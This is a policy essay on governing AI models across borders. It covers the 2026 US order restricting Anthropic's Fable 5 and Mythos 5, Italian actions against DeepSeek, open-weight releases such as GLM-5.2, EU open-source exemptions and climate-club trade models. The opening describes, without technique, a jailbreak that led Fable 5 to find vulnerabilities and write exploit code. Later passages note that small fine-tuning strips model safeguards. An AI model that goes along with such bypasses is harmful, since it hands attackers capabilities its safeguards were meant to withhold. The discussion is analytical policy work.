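On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

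The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. LBC reports that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

The government could therefore shut off a hosted model worldwide almost at once with an order to one company, but it couldn't get the narrower result it had asked for. With more notice, Anthropic could have asked for passports, but roughly half of Americans don't have one. Checking business customers would have been harder still, because an American company's account doesn't show the nationality of the employees who use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order would even have locked most engineers at American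 laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This is an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens, but a laboratory would still have had to check each of them.

The legal basis was unusual as well. The government didn't publish the order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but a letter about every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions, not the technology itself, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI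 Models* (2026), the order stretched laws about transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Hosting makes it easy to limit access to a short list of vetted customers, because the developer already knows everyone on it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models.

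Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government had therefore replaced a rule about who could use the model with one about what the model would do for anyone. The second kind of rule is much easier for a developer to follow, and it protects people against American attackers as well as foreign ones.

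It is doubtful that the original order protected anyone much. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case the jailbroken Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already get by downloading a Chinese model.

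### Italy and the DeepSeek app

In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator tried to block DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the chatbot's website still worked, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. DeepSeek claimed that it didn't operate in Italy, but the regulator treated the website as proof that it offered its service to Italians, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

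The regulator then wrote to an association of internet providers describing the offence, but didn't ask them to block the site because Italian law gave it no power to do so. Longo points out that Italy already makes providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football. The obstacle was therefore more legal than technical, and parliament could remove it, although a block still wouldn't stop people who route their traffic through another country.

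Italy's competition authority had more success with a narrower demand. It complained that DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek had said European law didn't apply to it, but in AGCM (2025), a decision of 16 December, the authority accepted a set of commitments from the company. DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian and a full Italian translation of its terms. The chat warning appears when a user writes in Italian, and the Italian terms appear when the user has an Italian IP address. A Swiss user who writes in Italian should therefore see the warning, but a tourist in Rome who writes in English may not.

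The authority described the translation as the site's first customisation for any one country. This fits the firm model well. A warning for one country costs DeepSeek almost nothing, while the privacy regulator's demands concerned how the company handles and where it stores data. DeepSeek also promised to reduce its models' false answers, partly by filtering training data more carefully. That would help users everywhere, but DeepSeek set no target, so the authority will find the promise hard to enforce.

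### After the weights are public

The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Only subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model that day, 13 June, and the weights followed on 16 June, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release the market's reply to the order, but they wrongly say that anyone could download the model on the first day. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, called the release partly a response to the American restrictions, Dataconomy reports. But a model of this size takes months to prepare, so the order can have influenced little more than the timing and the advertising. The model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, includes the promise "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

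The promise is accurate. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. By 17 June, Willison found nine companies offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. NVIDIA, the American chip company, added it to its catalogue on 2 July for use worldwide (*GLM-5.2*, 2026). The United States had put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, according to noze's *GLM 5.2*, but that list restricts what companies may export to Z.ai, whereas a download comes from Z.ai.

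If a regulator had persuaded Z.ai to add a safeguard on 17 June, the new version would have reached only the people who chose to install it. Z.ai couldn't have changed the copies on other companies' servers. The European Commission's power to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model has little force here, because Z.ai doesn't know who all its users are, and a user who returns a file can keep a copy.

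Tracing a model's origin gets harder with each generation of adaptation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from other models. Uploaders usually state which model they started from, but they can leave this out or get it wrong. An inspector who has both sets of weights can often show that one model came from the other, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. If the adapted model runs on a company's server, the inspector sees only its answers. If someone made the new model by distillation, its weights are entirely new, so comparing them with the original's would not show the link.

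A small amount of extra training can quickly remove a model's safeguards, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding cited by Gomes. A state can require a developer to build in refusals before publishing the weights, but the people those refusals are meant to stop are the most likely to remove them.

A ban after publication therefore mainly affects people who follow the law. If the EU banned GLM-5.2, a Dutch hospital would delete its copy because it has auditors, insurers and a reputation to consider, while a Dutch criminal group would keep using the model. The hospital would lose a tool it may have been using carefully, and the risk of attack would hardly change.

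Downloading a model's weights can be safer than using its hosted app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) objected to DeepSeek's app because it sent users' personal data to China unlawfully. If a German company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, the data stays in Germany. Whether open weights undermine a country's rules depends on which harm the rules are meant to prevent.

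Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Users who lose access would turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where regulators see less. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. The claim about dependence is strong. The claim about users relies mostly on evidence about chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden chatbots, which doesn't show how many people would seek out a banned open-weight model when a legal one was almost as good.

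Gomes also points out that users can strip the safeguards from a hosted model if its developer offers fine-tuning as a service. This doesn't make hosted models as risky as downloadable weights, because the developer can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or close the account. Nobody can do that when someone fine-tunes a copy on a private server.

### How long a restriction matters

A country that regulated only hosted models would leave out open-weight models that are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated the general gap using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity alone, the research group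 Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months on 16 October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Suppose a developer launches a hosted model on 1 January with all the safeguards that a strict country demands. If these gaps persist, anyone will be able to download a model of similar general ability around the start of April, and one with similar hacking skills in July or August. After that, the January model's safeguards no longer keep its abilities from a determined attacker. The condition still matters for the developer's newer, more capable models, but it only delays the spread of each dangerous ability by a few months.

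A few months can give software companies time to find and fix their own vulnerabilities with a strong model before attackers get anything comparable. That time is much harder to use against a biological threat, since a new vaccine usually takes longer than seven months to develop and distribute.

The gap also limits how long a regulator can reasonably take to review a hosted model. If a strict country took six months to review each one, as China did with Baidu's chatbot, its residents could download a similar model before the review finished. Some would, and the delay would have encouraged them to use the version with the fewest controls.

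Raschka's estimate depends on benchmark scores, and developers may tune their models to do well on those tests. According to *GLM-5*, Z.ai's page about its models, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on a test of working in a computer terminal, against 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Willison reports that GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 in a comparison of web design, but needs many more words per task than other open-weight models. Leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best existing models and the best downloadable ones is longer than three months.

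The gap isn't fixed either. Anthropic argues that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends significantly on distilling American models. If so, better checks on hosted models would also slow the development of open-weight ones. Anthropic presents this reliance on distillation as a reason to keep export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It doesn't estimate how much longer the gap would be without distillation.

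### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act relaxes some rules for open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or give special information to firms that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require companies with very many users to get permission. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta first.

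The exemption ends when a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. That sounds like a sensible limit, because it keeps the full duties for the most dangerous models. But some of the best open-weight models may be below it. Developers estimate training compute with the formula

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them at a time. It would therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 42 trillion tokens, which is more than most developers have reported using. So a model that beat nearly every closed competitor at web design in June may count as an ordinary one. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities,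 and it will probably need to do so more often as training becomes more efficient.

The rules for people who adapt a model have a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company could use nearly 2 × 10²⁴ and still count as a user of the model. Removing the safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Gomes is right that the most dangerous changes therefore carry no duties, though the threshold also exempts thousands of small firms that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. A rule based on what the change does to the model would work better, such as one that applied to anyone who publishes a version with weaker safeguards.

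Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to study how strictly a regulator should define "open". The regulator sets the threshold of openness a model must meet for the exemption and the penalty for developers who fall below it. The developer then decides how openly to release its model, and a second company decides how much to invest in fine-tuning it. They find that the best policy depends on how good the model is to begin with. For some models a higher penalty changes the developer's decision, and for others a higher threshold does.

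A very low threshold lets a developer publish very little and still claim the exemption, while under a very high one, a developer with a valuable model may prefer to keep the weights secret and accept the full duties. But the game concerns economic incentives, and a government worried about safety might be glad if the weights stayed secret. The regulator may also have little power over a foreign developer that sells nothing in its market and can ignore the penalty.

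### Licences that leave Europe out

A developer can also try to stay out of a strict market by refusing to license the model there. Meta's terms for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 (2024) and for Llama 4 (2025) grant no rights to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there, except as end users of a product that contains the model. Tencent's December 2024 licence for its video model HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea, and also forbids using the model's output there.

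These clauses deter a careful company in Lyon, especially because it would take over the developer's duties under EU law if it used the model anyway. But they don't stop anybody from downloading the file, and a less careful user can ignore them, since only the developer can enforce its licence and it has little reason to sue a hobbyist.

Meta's exception also lets an American start-up build a photo-editing app on Llama 4 and sell it to the French, even though a French start-up can't build the same app. If the EU's rules caused the exclusion, they have moved the business abroad while Europeans go on using the model. That is close to pure leakage, although the American seller still has to follow EU rules on the finished app.

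### A pump programmed with an uncertified model

Suppose a Brazilian company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its engineers used an open-weight model on the company's own server to write the software that calculates the dose. No regulator has tested or certified the model. The pump itself contains ordinary code and no AI. The company wants to sell it to hospitals in a country that has adopted the ban Trager and colleagues propose on products made with uncertified AI.

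An inspector might start by checking a product's code for signs that an uncertified model wrote it. Software that tries to recognise AI-written code makes mistakes, and engineers usually edit what a model gives them. Even a fairly good test could flag more products wrongly than correctly. If 100 out of 1,000 imported products involved an uncertified model, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 80 products correctly and 90 wrongly. Identifying which model wrote the code is also harder than telling that some model did. A developer can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's output, but someone who runs the model privately can often leave it out.

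The company's records would be better evidence. Programmers normally keep a history of every change to their code, and some tools record when an AI made the change. A hosted model also leaves invoices and developer logs, but the Brazilian company's private server leaves neither. The importing country could copy the carbon border charge and assume the worst unless the company proves otherwise. That would be harder for the pump maker than for a steel mill, which can prove how much coal it burned, because the pump maker would have to prove that its engineers never used a particular program. Invoices from a certified developer would show that the engineers used that developer's model, but they wouldn't rule out the use of others.

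The company may not know the answer itself. An engineer can use a coding tool without knowing which model it runs on, and a recent congressional report named the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, among American companies that use Chinese models. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The pump maker could therefore sign a false declaration even if its managers were honest. The declaration would still be worth having, because the importer could sue the pump maker over it and an employee with contrary evidence could report it.

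For most purposes, the country would do better to test the pump, because hospitals mainly need to know whether it works. Inspectors can check that it delivers the right dose, sounds an alarm when a tube is blocked and resists hacking, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. If the importer is legally responsible for a faulty pump, it also has a reason to ask how the manufacturer checked the code.

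Product tests miss flaws that appear only in rare conditions, but they also missed such flaws when humans wrote the code. They also do nothing about harm from the model itself, such as unlawful training or its use by criminals. The ban is supposed to reduce those harms by taking customers away from uncertified developers. In this example, the developer gave the model away and earned nothing from the pump, so a ban would not reduce its income.

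The task is easier if the product itself uses AI when it operates. Suppose the pump sends patients' readings to a model on a server, which recommends a dose. An inspector can observe the connection, ask for the contract with the model's developer and test the recommendations. If the model runs on a chip in the pump, the manufacturer can hand over the model file. Only the use of AI in design and programming leaves so little evidence, and nearly every manufactured product will soon involve that use.

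### Where a regulator can still intervene

Most people use even open-weight models through a company. GLM-5.2 is 1.51 terabytes, more than the combined memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A version compressed to half the size would fit, but such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting one, or paying a host for each request, is much cheaper. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models make up about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, up from under 2% in late 2024. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they like to switch between models. But all of this use passes through a company that a state could regulate.

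Cloud companies are the most useful of these intermediaries. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify their identities and cut off any that break the rules. A cloud company can already tell roughly whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute it uses. But it can't tell what data the customer is training on, or whether the customer ran a safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with less oversight unless many countries adopt the scheme.

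The scheme would also require some cloud companies to police themselves or their best customers, because some leading developers own their data centres or are close partners of a cloud company. It is aimed at very large workloads, and someone who rents one server to run a downloaded model looks like thousands of ordinary customers.

Model repositories such as Hugging Face could remove a model or block downloads from a given country. This would help most in the first hours, before other sites had copies. It would also affect companies that choose models from the repository's listings, since they rarely look elsewhere. App stores reach far more people, but they don't always cooperate. When the Berlin commissioner reported DeepSeek's app, EU law left the decision to Apple and Google. In August 2025 the app was still available in Germany, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Google had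 said it didn't intend to remove it, and Apple hadn't answered.

Large deployers, such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, are probably the easiest to regulate. They keep records, fear fines and can hold their suppliers to the same requirements. Gartner's survey suggests that they don't fully control how their staff use AI, but an employee who secretly uses a chatbot for emails is a smaller problem than a bank that uses an untested model for all its loans.

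Restricting chip supply is the least precise control, because a chip can run any model. It also limits training more effectively than use. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. They would make up only 5% of a 100,000-chip training cluster but would fill more than 600 eight-chip servers, each able to run a compressed version of a leading open-weight model. Gomes would like chips to verify what people run on them, but most chips already in use can't do this and will keep working for years.

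These controls could together cover most commercial use, but the people they miss are disproportionately those who intend harm. Suppose a million people in a country use a banned open-weight model, and 50 of them are planning serious attacks. Pressure on hosts, app stores and employers leads 95% of the ordinary users to switch to a certified model, but only 10 of the 50 attackers. Harm from biased or unreliable answers then falls by about 95%, while harm from attacks falls by 20% at most, and by less if the remaining 40 attackers are the most capable.

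Regulators can improve the second figure somewhat. An attacker who needs to run a very large model for weeks will probably rent servers, and a cloud company that checks identities will deter some attackers and help the police find others. Smaller models are harder to control because, as Gomes notes, people can already run compressed versions of them on home computers, where no company is involved. As those models improve, attackers will have less need to rent servers.

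For the most dangerous abilities, then, the condition has to apply before a developer publishes the weights. A strict country can't forbid a Chinese company to publish weights in China. But many developers that give away weights also sell something. Z.ai sells subscriptions to its coding service and charges for its API, and Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has a large cloud business. A country could refuse to let a developer sell any hosted service in its market unless the developer had tested its open-weight models before releasing them. A developer that earned enough in that market would then have a reason to avoid a careless release.

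## Whether other governments join, retaliate or split away

Usually only a developer's own government can forbid it to publish a dangerous model's weights. A country with stricter rules can make refusing to regulate less attractive to that government, but can't order it to regulate.

When a large market sets a condition on sales, a foreign government has four options. It can adopt the standard at home, leave its exporters to deal with the condition, retaliate in the hope of getting the condition dropped, or build up a separate market that doesn't depend on the strict country's customers. If leaving it to the exporters counts as zero, the government should adopt the standard when

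$$H + rL - C > \max(0,\; pL - K,\; M)$$

- $L$ is what the condition costs the country's exporters.
- $r$ is the share of that loss that disappears if the government adopts the standard.
- $H$ is the benefit of safer models to the country's own people.
- $C$ is the cost of adopting the standard, including any military or scientific advantage the country gives up.
- $p$ is the chance that retaliation gets the condition dropped, and $K$ is the cost of the dispute.
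- $M$ is the net gain from a separate market, which is often negative.

The design of the condition determines $r$. If the strict country tests each product, exporters have to pass the tests whatever their government does, so $r$ is close to 0. If it instead certifies whole countries, $r$ can be close to 1. The table uses invented numbers.

| Government | Adopt | Retaliate | Separate market | Best choice |
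|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small exporter, condition on countries ($r$ = 1) | 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 | 0.05 × 8 − 5 = −4.6 | −10 | Adopt |
| Small exporter, condition on products ($r$ = 0.25) | 2 + 2 − 6 = −2 | 0.05 × 8 − 5 = −4.6 | −10 | Leave it to exporters |
| Powerful exporter ($r$ = 1) | 5 + 20 − 40 = −15 | 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4 | −5 | Retaliate |
| Large home market, few exports ($r$ = 1) | 5 + 4 − 40 = −31 | 0.1 × 4 − 6 = −5.6 | 3 | Separate market |

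Real governments don't calculate like this, and companies lobby them from both sides. An exporter that already meets the foreign standard may want its rivals at home to meet it too, while companies that sell only at home have good reason to object.

### A club with tariffs

The best-known attempt to make joining pay comes from climate economics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from the problem that a country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of the model, a government acting alone sets a carbon price of

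$$\tau_i = \theta_i\gamma$$

where $\theta_i$ is the country's share of world output and $\gamma$ is the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does worldwide. If that damage is $25, a country with a tenth of world output charges only $2.50. With countries of their actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of what would be best for the world.

Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth of the efficient level. Members of a larger group would do better by leaving, because the agreed price is so far above what each would choose alone.

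Nordhaus therefore proposes a club whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other high-income countries are already members, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| American decision | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect on trade | Net benefit |
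|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| Join, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if the tariff is 4%. Much of that gain comes from tariffs on countries still outside, so it shrinks as they join. If every other region had joined and the tariff were 2%, the United States would lose about $10 billion in trade by staying out, only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

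Nordhaus modelled 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, not even a 10% tariff brought everyone in, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the tariff's cost to outsiders stays the same. At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because so many countries stayed out. An AI club that set too demanding a standard could similarly end up covering fewer models.

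Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he would change trade law to forbid retaliation. This is a big assumption, especially at the start, when a few members would face many angry outsiders. Nordhaus also warns that the proposal is dangerous for the world trading system, and he presents it as an extended example rather than a treaty ready to sign.

### Why matching costs attracts fewer members

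A border adjustment is milder because it charges imports only what domestic producers already pay. Nordhaus found that such charges do little to make countries join, since they don't apply to most emissions. American coal plants, for example, were a major source of emissions, but the United States exported less than 1% of its electricity.

If a country emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 10 million of them from making goods for the EU, an EU border charge of $100 a tonne comes to $1 billion. If the country adopts the same carbon price, its own treasury collects that $1 billion, but its companies must also pay for the other 490 million tonnes. A 4% tariff on exports worth $100 billion would cost four times the border charge, and the country couldn't avoid it by cutting emissions from its steel alone.

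*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would, by itself, deliver only 3.4% of what globally optimal carbon pricing could. But *Measures to enhance the effectiveness of international climate agreements* (Al Khourdajie and Finus, 2020) finds, in a simple trade model, that border adjustments can sustain large agreements, even ones that include every country, as long as any country may join. The adjustments remove much of the competitive advantage of staying out, so members have less to fear from outsiders.

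Al Khourdajie and Finus warn against letting existing members refuse new ones, as trade agreements usually do, because this may benefit the members but leave the world as a whole worse off. Members of an AI club would be tempted to refuse entrants, since they might enjoy having fewer competitors. They might also favor allies, as the Biden administration's short-lived chip rule did when it sorted countries mainly by alliance. A club meant to spread safety rules would have to admit even a rival that met them.

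A later study of escalating threats, *Enforcing Climate Agreements* (Elboghdadly and Finus, 2024), is less encouraging. It finds that border adjustments generally help to enforce cooperation but fail whenever full cooperation would bring the largest gains.

### Who would adopt the EU's carbon price?

Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz (2026) apply this reasoning to CBAM in *The potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to foster climate cooperation*. They combine a trade model covering 43 countries and 56 sectors with a game in which the EU's carbon price is $100 a tonne and each government either lets its exporters pay the EU's charge or adopts its own carbon price. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where two of them work, summarises the results in *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026).

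| Policy | Leakage | Fall in global emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon price alone | 40% | 305 |
| EU carbon price with CBAM | 15% | 399 |
| The same, after other governments respond | – | 691 |

With the carbon price alone, the EU cuts its own emissions by 505 million tonnes, but emissions elsewhere rise by about 200 million. Foreign factories take over some of the production, and fossil fuels become cheaper because Europe buys less of them. Judging by the figures, CBAM shrinks the EU's own cut to about 470 million tonnes, presumably because more industry stays in Europe. Global emissions are still 94 million tonnes lower than with the carbon price alone.

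Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then adopt carbon pricing to avoid the charge. Their policies raise the global cut by another 292 million tonnes, three times as much as CBAM achieves by reducing leakage. In this model, CBAM's main benefit comes from changing other governments' policies.

All four already price some of their carbon at less than $100 a tonne, so "adopting" would mean a large increase. Beaufils and colleagues also find that the number of countries that join depends heavily on how easily buyers switch between suppliers. Covering more products or indirect emissions brings in more countries, while refunding the carbon price to exporters makes the coalition unattractive. Wider coverage could bring in the United States, but China would currently join only if the carbon price was below $20 a tonne. An earlier version, *The Potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to Foster Climate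 Cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2024), found that future extensions could attract every country except China, India and Russia.

There is some evidence that governments respond to border measures. Bruegel's *To what extent can the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism spur global* (2026) finds that countries whose exports were more exposed to CBAM were significantly more likely to adopt carbon pricing after the EU announced the plan in 2019, though mostly in richer countries. *The external impact of EU climate policy* follows 32 countries from 2019 to 2024 and finds a shift from opposition towards cooperation and new policies from 2021 onwards. Some of the most exposed countries, such as Turkey, also have other reasons to follow EU law, so CBAM probably doesn't explain all of the change.

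### Different obligations for different countries

In *Carbon Taxes, Carbon Border Adjustments, and the World Trade Organization*, Ferguson, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2026) use a model with 19 regions and 17 sectors to look for an agreement that works without penalty tariffs.

| Arrangement | Average carbon tax | Fall in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the world | $51.25 | 49.8% |
| Each government acts alone, no border charge | $3.97 | 9.6% |
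| Each acts alone, border charge without export refunds | $7.45 | 14.1% |
| Club with one tax for all and no payments between members | $29.67 | 38.0% |
| Club with a different tax for each country | $50.66 | 49.6% |

A border charge helps a little while governments set carbon taxes alone, particularly without export refunds, because each country can then pass some of its tax on to foreign buyers. The charge is no longer useful once governments cooperate. The larger gain comes from letting the taxes differ between countries, from about $37 to $58, so that every member is at least as well off as it would be without carbon taxes.

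Ferguson and colleagues then ask whether a single country would do better by leaving and benefiting from the others' efforts. Under any uniform tax, at least one country would, unless members pay one another. An agreement can keep China in by setting its tax at $27.48 while the other members' taxes average $60.86, and emissions still fall by 47%.

This solution suits carbon much better than AI. An extra tonne cut in Germany makes up for a tonne that China doesn't cut, but stricter tests in Germany don't make an untested model in China any safer. An AI club could vary deadlines, paperwork and who pays among its members, but it couldn't safely exempt a leading developer from the tests that matter most.

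### How far the models apply to AI

A club of the EU and the four countries that join in the Potsdam model would leave out the United States and China, the two that matter most. It would have other leverage, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. But refusing to supply these parts would be far harsher than setting a condition on sales, and Taiwan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their defence.

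Governments may also have far more to lose by joining. A government that sees AI as a source of military power will count any slowdown as a loss of security, much as if the carbon price were $100 instead of $25. A rule that covers only sales avoids some of this loss, because the armed forces can use a model before it goes on sale. A rule on training would also affect military models, unless the government exempted them.

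The threat of losing European sales is weaker against a country with a large home market. Most AI sales are outside the EU and so beyond its reach. Chinese developers have hundreds of millions of customers at home, and they can give away their models' weights to gain influence abroad. A 2% tariff on all Chinese exports to the EU would threaten China much more than losing chatbot sales there, but it would also make Europeans pay more for millions of products unrelated to AI.

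If every other government slows its AI developers down, the last country without rules can take the lead. Members can remove most of its commercial gain by shutting its products out of their markets, since hardly any foreign customers would be left. The country could still gain an advantage by using the models at home for research, cyberattacks or weapons. A single dangerous model could also make an AI club fail, whereas a carbon club can achieve most of its emissions cuts without one stubborn country. Nordhaus left this kind of catastrophic threshold out of his carbon-club model, and expected it to make stable membership harder to predict.

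In one respect, cooperation may be easier on AI than on climate. The United States would keep only about $4 of every $25 of climate benefit from cutting its emissions, but much of the harm from biased, unreliable or easily misused models falls on people in the country where a developer has most of its customers. A government may therefore want safety rules even if nobody threatens its exporters. This motive fits the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois better than fear of losing European sales does.

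A government that adopts carbon pricing also keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. Requiring safety tests brings in no such revenue, so a foreign government needs some other reward for doing so, such as automatic acceptance of its regulator's decisions.

### American retaliation

The United States has responded to European digital rules mostly with threats. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that lawmakers wanted an investigation under Section 301, a 1974 law that allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American commerce. They targeted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but not the AI Act.

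Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The next day, President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He also threatened to impose high tariffs as soon as possible, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* ("Trump threatens the EU with huge retaliatory tariffs: why another 301 investigation?"). Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted there, said the tariffs could fall mainly on European exporters with no connection to technology.

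The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so even an extra 1% tariff would come to over €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same, or about six times the Google fine. The threat was also credible, since in November 2026 the US Trade Representative made Section 301 findings against 14 economies in a separate dispute about excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

Trade threats have sometimes worked. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, which makes it far easier to threaten than France. France has kept its own tax since 2019 despite repeated threats, including one in June 2026 of a 100% tariff on French wine. Trump also threatened that month to put a 100% tariff on imports from any EU country planning a new digital tax,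 according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

The United States has also put its demands into trade deals. In a joint statement of August 2025, it and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". South Korea promised that November that its laws on digital services wouldn't discriminate against American companies. Washington can invoke such promises later. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reported in August that the United States was citing an earlier EU pledge to demand weaker supply-chain laws. Those laws make large companies responsible for environmental and social harm at their foreign suppliers, so they resemble a border measure on how products are made.

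The United States has so far taken no comparable action against the AI Act, but the AI Office could not fine developers until August 2026. A maximum fine on a large developer could be similar in size to Google's. The United States could also withhold AI models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, and a government that depends on American models has to consider that possibility. Foreign steelmakers have no such power over the EU, because the EU can buy steel elsewhere.

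### Did pressure delay the AI Act?

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026, after more than a year of American complaints. The Commission had rejected calls for a pause a year earlier, and the timing makes American pressure a plausible cause.

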